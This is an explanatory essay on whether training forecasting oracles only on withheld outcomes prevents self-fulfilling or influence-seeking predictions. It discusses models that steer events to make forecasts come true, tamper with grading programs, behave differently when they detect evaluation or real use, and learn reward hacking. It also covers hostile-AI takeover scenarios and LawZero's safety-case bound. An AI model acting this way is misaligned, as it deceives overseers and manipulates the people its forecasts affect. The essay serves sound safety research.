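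Selection other than gradient descent can also favor predictors that influence outcomes. The paper's examples are population-based training and economic competition. Clean training labels don't prevent this. The newspaper can choose among its own models by scoring them only on events whose forecasts it withheld, but it can't control how customers choose between forecasters. It could publish the withheld forecasts once the outcomes were known, so that customers could compare forecasters on events whose forecasts nobody had read in advance. Customers might still choose a rival with a more impressive record on forecasts published before the event.

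Developers might build powerful models without gradients, for example by evolutionary search. Whether the search rewards influence would then depend on which outcomes it uses to select models. Selecting on withheld outcomes would remove that reward, but a search that tests thousands of candidates could soon overfit a small holdout.

A model trained only on historical data could still generalize badly to settings where its forecasts can affect events. Clean labels can't rule this out, because they all come from events the model could not affect.

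Training on clean labels can also be slow to remove manipulation that a model has already learned. In a simulation with eight possible actions, *Joint Scoring Rules* started with models that had learned to manipulate a decision-maker. Removing the reward for manipulation, which the paper compares to training on historical data, reduced the manipulation. Scoring two differing predictions from the same model against each other reduced it faster and further.

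### Choosing models on withheld outcomes

To close this route, operators have to use withheld outcomes for every choice that depends on accuracy, including when to stop training, which settings to keep and which version to publish. Bengio and colleagues also forbid selecting checkpoints based on the consequences of deploying the checkpoints' answers.

All the candidates should forecast the same withheld cases. If two versions serve different cities and the newspaper scores each on forecasts it withheld in that version's city, a version that had spent a year making local depositors more predictable could still win. Comparing both on the same cases removes this advantage. It doesn't require withholding any more forecasts, because every candidate can make forecasts that the newspaper doesn't publish.

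The newspaper can still withdraw a model because its forecasts cause runs, since rejecting a model for harm doesn't reward it for making events easier to predict.

Choosing between models takes many labels. If the unread risk is 0.30, a model that outputs 0.30 has an expected Brier loss only 0.01 lower than one that outputs 0.40. The difference in loss on a single bank has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so the newspaper needs about 660 withheld outcomes for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Distinguishing 0.30 from 0.35 takes about 2,600 outcomes, which is more than five years of labels at ε = 0.05.

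Reusing the same labels for many comparisons adds another error, because the best-scoring candidate is usually also a lucky one. *Falsifiable Compositional Reasoning in Time Series Forecasting* (2026) gives the size of this bias for the best of M candidates as roughly

σ√(2 ln M / T),

where σ is the standard deviation of the loss on a single case and T is the effective number of independent cases. With 80 candidates, 500 labels and σ = 0.18, the winner's loss would look about 0.024 too low.

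The actual bias is probably smaller. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured it on 58 datasets by comparing the best test score with the test score of the model that separate validation data would have picked. The gap was 0.11 percentage points of accuracy with 2 candidates and 0.27 with 80, about a fifth of what a similar formula allowed. Candidates scored on the same cases share much of their luck, which cancels out in a comparison. But a fifth of 0.024 is still about 0.005, as much as the newspaper would gain by correcting a forecast that was 7 points off. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) finds that the bias builds up mainly in small samples, before one candidate has pulled clearly ahead. A small holdout may never have enough cases for that to happen.

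*BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) found that, across five collections of prediction tasks, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the updates that looked better on the data used to choose them did not improve performance on separate data. When the apparent gain was half a percentage point or less, the share was 38% to 64%.

In Sunaryono's remedy, operators split the labels into three parts, choose an update using two of them and test it on the third, repeating the process so that each part is used once for testing. They accept the update only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a fixed margin. This reduced the share of false improvements to at most 1.7%. However, the experiments used 2,430 labeled cases per decision, or 1,000 for small datasets. The newspaper would need two to five years to collect that many.

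Repeated tuning is harder to correct for, because each new candidate depends on how the previous ones scored. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, put an algorithm called Thresholdout between the analyst and the holdout. It compares a model's results on the training data and the holdout. If they are close, the analyst learns only that; otherwise, the algorithm returns the holdout result with random noise added. Each answer reveals so little about the holdout that analysts can safely ask far more questions, provided the two results don't diverge too often.

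This method assumes that the training data and the holdout come from the same distribution, so the newspaper would need clean labels in both. If it compared exposed training outcomes with withheld holdout outcomes, its own influence would make the results disagree, and it would soon use up the number of disagreements that the guarantee allows.

A running holdout also has an advantage over a fixed test set because new outcomes keep arriving. The newspaper can freeze its candidate models in January, score them on the year's withheld outcomes and only then add those labels to the training data. This gives it a fresh test each year, but the winning model is a year old by the time the newspaper picks it. With 500 labels, the newspaper would have an 80% chance of distinguishing a correct model from one that was 11 or 12 points off.

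## Whether a predictor trained on clean labels can still seek influence

Suppose the newspaper has dealt with all of these routes. It trains only on banks whose forecasts nobody read, and it chooses between models using the same kind of outcome. The forecasts that count in training had no effect on the banks, so the model can't earn a better score by changing what depositors do. But clean labels don't guarantee anything about how the model behaves on the other 95% of its forecasts, which people read but the newspaper never uses for training.

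Predictors with very different aims can make the same forecasts on cases where nobody reads the forecast. The table uses the same banks as before, whose risk of a run is 0.30 if the forecast goes unread and 0.1 + 0.8p after the newspaper publishes a forecast of p.

| What the model aims to do | Forecast if it expects no readers | Forecast if it expects readers | Runs per 1,000 banks after publication |
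|---|---|---|---|
| Report the unread risk | 0.30 | 0.30 | 340 |
| Report how likely a run actually is | 0.30 | 0.50 | 500 |
| Get the lowest Brier loss | 0.30 | 0 or 1 | 100 or 900 |

These models would have identical training records, and more clean labels wouldn't help tell them apart. Outputs of 0.30 and 0.50 are honest answers to different questions, but a model that outputs 0 or 1 is using its forecast to make the bank more predictable.

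In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes call a predictor consequence-blind if it chooses its forecasts without regard to their effects. They consider this the safest kind of predictor, but they don't expect training to produce one by default and know of no way to make that outcome more likely.

They are more hopeful about honesty. A model that reports its estimates and a model that maximizes its score must both estimate the probabilities, but the score-maximizer must also work out which report would score best. On clean data that extra step never changes the answer, so training may favor the simpler model that leaves it out. The two models can behave differently when a published forecast changes the risk. Suppose publishing 80% would make the risk 80%, and publishing 30% would make it 30%. The score-maximizer would publish 80%, because its expected loss is 0.16 instead of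 0.21, while the honest model could publish either, since both would be accurate.

This is a reason to expect honest reports rather than forecasts of 0 or 1, but it doesn't favor 0.30 over 0.50. "How likely is a run?" is arguably a simpler question than "How likely would a run be if nobody read this forecast?", and both have the same answer throughout training.

A model's aims could also extend beyond the current question. A model that aimed for the highest total accuracy over its lifetime would benefit from a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that aimed for the least total error would benefit if people stopped asking. A model that aimed to make its past forecasts come true could use an answer in April to alarm depositors at a bank it had rated risky in March. Rubi and Johannes think training may well produce a model that treats each question separately, but that current methods can't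 guarantee this or test for it.

### The 2019 debate

A trained model may pursue a different aim from the one its training rewarded, which AI safety researchers call the problem of inner alignment. This problem came up in the discussion of Dai's 2019 post on counterfactual oracles, after Turner objected that an oracle might hack its grading program.

Dai distinguished a model that minimizes its true loss, the actual distance between forecast and outcome, from one that minimizes its recorded loss, the number the grading program outputs. The second would tamper with the program if it got the chance. The two would behave identically in every training episode without tampering, so the developers couldn't tell from the labels which one they had.

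Dai then noticed that minimizing true loss isn't safe either, because a model can do so by changing the outcome. If the newspaper's model had stored a forecast of 0.30 for a bank and could escape its protected storage, preventing the run would reduce its true loss. Developers would therefore want a model that minimizes true loss while acting as if it had no influence on the label. Dai called this a "rather unnatural kind of agent" and thought it would be harder to train than a model that didn't tamper with the grader.

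In a discussion of whether training could produce aims that extend across episodes, a commenter named Ofer described an algorithm that randomizes all of a model's parameters whenever the model fails a question and otherwise leaves them unchanged. Each update depends on only one question, but the models that last are those that keep succeeding, including any that make later questions easier.

Dai replied that gradient descent works differently because it follows the loss on the current question. Suppose the newspaper's model lowers its forecast by w to make later questions easier, so that it outputs 0.30 − w. On a withheld case its expected loss is

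0.21 + w²,

which has a slope of 2w. Each update therefore shrinks w, however much the model would gain later. Ofer accepted this for gradient descent but thought the original argument still applied to evolutionary algorithms, a concern that population-based training later bore out.

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger was only partly reassured, because models that care about later episodes might be simpler or easier for training to find, even if nothing rewards them for caring. Reinforcement learning often trains an agent to value rewards over many steps, then ends the episode at an artificial boundary. In the real world, where actions in one episode can affect the next, Hubinger thought the natural generalization was to keep valuing rewards past that boundary. Dai answered that an oracle trained by supervised learning needn't have any steps within an episode, so it has no such tendency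 to generalize.

Christiano added that most algorithms in common use converge, at least roughly, to optimizing each episode separately. He knew of no mechanical test for this, so developers have to ask whether each algorithm makes a model with a particular property more likely.

Dai's argument is convincing when a far-sighted aim reduces the model's accuracy on scored questions, as it does whenever w isn't zero. It doesn't apply to a model that adjusts its forecasts only when it predicts with certainty that they won't be scored. That model has w = 0 on every training case, so the gradient doesn't penalize this behavior. Dai came to doubt that blocking failures one by one made sense, because inner alignment could fail in so many ways.

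### When the model can't tell who will read its answer

The strongest reply is that a model can't behave one way in training and another in use if it can't predict the counterfactual oracle's random draw.

Take a model that aims for the lowest Brier loss on the current question and knows that the newspaper will publish 95% of forecasts. Its expected loss is

0.95[0.1 + 0.6p(1 − p)] + 0.05[0.21 + (p − 0.3)²] = 0.11 + 0.54p − 0.52p²,

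which is lowest at p = 0. It would therefore output 0 for every bank, including the ones that turn out to be withheld. On those its expected loss is 0.30, compared with 0.21 for an honest forecast, so training pushes it back towards 0.30. An influence-seeking model can't avoid the penalty without also giving up the influence.

This protection disappears if the model's input shows which answers people will read. Suppose it marks the 200 forecasts a year on the editor's priority list, which the newspaper never withholds. A model that outputs 0 for the priority forecasts and 0.30 for all the others has a perfect training record. If the newspaper withheld 5% of the priority forecasts, it would get about ten relevant labels a year, but the expected difference in average loss between forecasts of 0 and 0.30 would be only about as large as its standard error. An editor would notice a row of zeros,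 but might not notice forecasts that were all a few points too low.

A model trained only on old outcomes has an even easier clue, because today's date shows that its answers are in use. Rubi and Johannes point out that randomly hiding live forecasts can therefore train a different model than historical data would, because people would ordinarily have read each hidden forecast. The clues don't have to be obvious to a person. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which AI systems detected evaluations and adjusted their behavior.

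### Self-fulfilling forecasts the model has never seen

A later objection is that a highly capable model could infer that self-fulfilling forecasts exist even if its developers had removed every example from its training. Language models learn this directly from text about bank runs and economic theory, and clean labels don't remove that knowledge.

Knowing this doesn't give the model a reason to exploit it, but one participant in an online discussion described how the knowledge could still cause harm. Someone asks an oracle to complete a text. The oracle considers the possibility that a hostile AI has taken over and filled the solar system with copies of one completion, designed to corrupt any oracle that reads it. Those copies would outnumber all other completions, so the oracle outputs that text as the most likely continuation. Doing so corrupts the oracle and brings about the takeover.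 Another participant found this far-fetched and thought AI agents were a more compelling worry.

Dai's post had listed a less exotic version. An oracle might predict that a hostile AI or an unfriendly government will one day control its training signal, and then give the answer that this controller would reward.

These scenarios depend on the oracle giving a lot of weight to a strange hypothesis. A numerical forecast offers some protection, because it averages over all the hypotheses. If the model gives a takeover before June a probability of one in a million, that possibility can change its forecast for Northgate Bank by at most one in a million. An oracle that writes text has less of this protection, because it has to choose one completion.

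*Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues more broadly that the model that best predicts the data probably plans towards outcomes, because planning is a more general ability than any collection of rules of thumb. A reader replied that developers fit a model to past observations and extrapolate, rather than confining a planning agent and asking it for forecasts. That describes the procedure accurately, but it doesn't show what kind of model the procedure finds.

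### LawZero's ban on rewarding consequences

LawZero's safety case is meant to show that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. LawZero's design comes from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which proposed it as a safer alternative to building AI agents. LawZero says that training today's assistants to please people teaches them to "care" about the consequences of their outputs.

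Its remedy, consequence-invariance, requires that training never favor a predictor for the effects of deploying its answers. The training objective, the updates and the choice of checkpoints can't depend on those effects, even predicted or hoped-for ones. Developers may still train the predictor to forecast consequences accurately, including harmful ones.

Bengio and colleagues also define the idea mathematically. Let σ be a rearrangement of possible futures that leaves the past alone and preserves the probabilities in the predictor's starting assumptions. For example, σ could swap heads and tails for a fair coin that someone will toss after deployment. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ and every question about y given x,

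Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor the same way when the effects of its predictions are rearranged. A rule that favored predictors for making heads more likely would fail this test. If their effects were swapped with those of predictors that made tails more likely, the rule would favor that second group instead.

In the random walk mentioned earlier, where the released forecast sets the odds of a point's next step, left and right are mirror images. If a consequence-invariant predictor pulls the point towards +5 on one side of zero, it must therefore pull equally hard towards −5 on the other. This means it can't steer the point to +5 from every starting position, but it can steer it to zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

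Many real events lack this symmetry. For example, σ can't simply swap a run that has a 30% chance with a quiet spring that has a 70% chance, because the two aren't equally likely. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of the protection depends on how many suitable symmetries exist, but they don't analyze how many there are.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

The main theorem concerns serious harms that would require many coordinated errors, such as an AI system gradually escaping human oversight. Developers choose a harm, and a predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers would raise the odds of that harm by more than a set amount, even when a guardrail withholds answers it estimates are too risky.

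The proof groups all possible predictors by their training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training raises that share within a group. After training, the dangerous share of each group is then at most C × R. Averaging over the groups gives

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

If at most one predictor in a million is dangerous at any level of loss, and training raises that share at most a hundredfold, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in 10,000. If training could raise the share a millionfold, the bound would be 1, which is uninformative.

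| Claim | Status in the paper |
|---|---|
| The exact Bayesian answer to every question is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most C × R | Proved, provided C is finite |
| C is small | Argued from consequence-invariance |
| R is small | Argued from the number of errors a serious harm would require |
| Exact Bayesian answers are safe behind the guardrail | Assumed |

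The mathematics is simple, and Bengio and colleagues call the theorem "algebraic" once the limit on C is assumed. The safety case depends on whether C and R are small.

The paper illustrates R with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might take 100 wrong safety judgments per user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors made any particular error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. The paper notes that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

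The illustration's weak point is assuming independent errors, because a single flaw could cause all 10,000. If one predictor in a thousand consistently underestimated the danger of gradual persuasion, and that was enough to cause the harm, R would be at least 0.001.

The argument for a small C is that training contains no signal about the harm, so it could favor dangerous predictors only by accident, for instance if they happened to have unusually large gradients. Consequence-invariance removes one obvious reason for C to be large, but it doesn't determine its value. Bengio and colleagues suggest comparing predictors with the same loss to see whether features such as their gradients reveal which ones are dangerous. Researchers could also search for dangerous predictors at a given loss. Such a search could refute the claim that R is small by finding many of them, but it couldn't prove the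 claim.

Some AI safety researchers have also counted possible models but reached the opposite conclusion. They have argued that a great many hidden goals are compatible with high scores in training, so training will probably produce a model with one of them. Critics answered that, by the same reasoning, neural networks should memorize their training data and fail on everything new, which they don't. This objection also applies to LawZero's argument, because the rarity of dangerous predictors among random ones is weak evidence of which predictors training finds.

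Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that training might produce a predictor with a hidden aim. They reply that such a predictor would either reveal its planning in its explanations, where auditors could find it, or make coordinated errors that raise its training loss. They concede that the audit might miss beliefs the predictor can't put into words. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, so it must answer the same question the same way in training and in use. But a question can contain context showing that it comes from real use, and errors on such questions raise the training loss only if training includes similar ones. The design therefore requires training to give some weight to questions about safety.

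The theorem covers harms that take many coordinated errors. The newspaper's problem is largely outside it, because one published forecast can start a bank run. The theorem also doesn't cover misuse or honest mistakes. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release, calls the argument "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee".

### Experiments with correct labels

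There is good evidence that correct labels don't ensure a model learns the intended rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an AI agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, tested something similar in three language models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. They trained the models on multiple-choice questions in which the note "Reward: 5" appeared beside the correct option and "Reward: 0" beside the others. Every training label was correct. When they moved the "5" to a wrong option, the models chose that option on 97% to 100% of questions. Models trained without the notes chose it on 12% to 16%.

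An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the models still averaged 72% to 78% correct when the notes were removed. The wording of the note hardly mattered in training, and the nonsense word "Florp" worked just as well. In two of the models, an instruction to ignore the notes made little difference.

The note's reliability in training mattered much more. On a set of science questions, one model followed misleading notes 94.6% of the time if the notes had always been right in training, but only 5.3% of the time if they had been right in half the cases. Similarly, *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) rewarded models on questions whose correct answer was always option A, and the models learned to favor that position. Further training without the pattern reversed this preference unevenly.

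Jia and Wu's result shows how one learned rule can cause the same error on nearly every question, which is relevant to LawZero's estimate of R. They caution that the result doesn't show that a model has acquired a goal, and they found no sign of broader misbehavior. The comparison with LawZero's design is also imperfect, because the notes helped the models find the right answers in training, whereas LawZero's design is supposed to contain no comparable signal for harm.

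Training a forecaster on clean labels leaves a similar ambiguity, because "what will happen" and "what would happen if nobody read this" always agree in the training data. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) favors training in situations where the intended goal and its substitute differ. For a forecaster, they differ when people read the forecast, and clean-label designs exclude those cases. The newspaper couldn't simply add them back, because once it has published a forecast about a bank, it can't observe what would have happened if nobody had read it, so it has no outcome to use as a clean label.

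Correct labels can also reinforce bad reasoning. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave a model programming tasks with a faulty test and a prompt that encouraged it to cheat by writing code just to pass the test. They discarded every solution that cheated, removed that prompt and trained other models on the remaining 146 solutions.

Cheating increased in GPT-4o. It fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had cheated often to begin with, but every model tested still cheated more than it did after standard training. One reader objected to this comparison because standard training kept the encouraging prompt and so may have just taught models to follow instructions.

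The reasoning that the model wrote before each solution may explain this. Half of these texts mentioned a test case and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, even though the final code was honest. Turner thinks training reinforces the reasoning behind an answer along with the answer. One reader suggested checking this by training on the final answers alone, and Azarbal agreed that the test would be valuable.

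Forecasters that write out their reasoning could have the same problem. Suppose the newspaper's model writes about how to calm depositors and then outputs an accurate 0.30 for a bank whose forecast is withheld. The label is clean, but training on it would reinforce that reasoning along with the accurate forecast.

Azarbal has also described a reverse method, in which developers generate answers under a prompt that discourages misbehavior, then train the model to give the same answers under a more permissive prompt. The newspaper could similarly collect forecasts made with a notice saying that nobody will read them, then train the model to give the same forecasts with a notice saying that they will be published. This might teach the model to report the risk as it would be if nobody read the forecast in both cases, unless it learned to recognize when the notice was false.

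None of these experiments tested a forecaster whose answers could change the event, and nobody appears to have published a direct test. Researchers could run one with simulated banks whose depositors respond in a known way. They would train a model only on outcomes from cases where nobody read the forecast, then ask it about the same bank twice, changing only whether they tell it that depositors will see the forecast. If the forecast stayed at 0.30, the model would be reporting the risk when nobody reads the forecast. A move to 0.50 would mean that it was predicting the effect of publication, and a move towards 0 or 1 would be evidence that it was trying to influence depositors. A model that recognized the simulation might still behave differently with real depositors.
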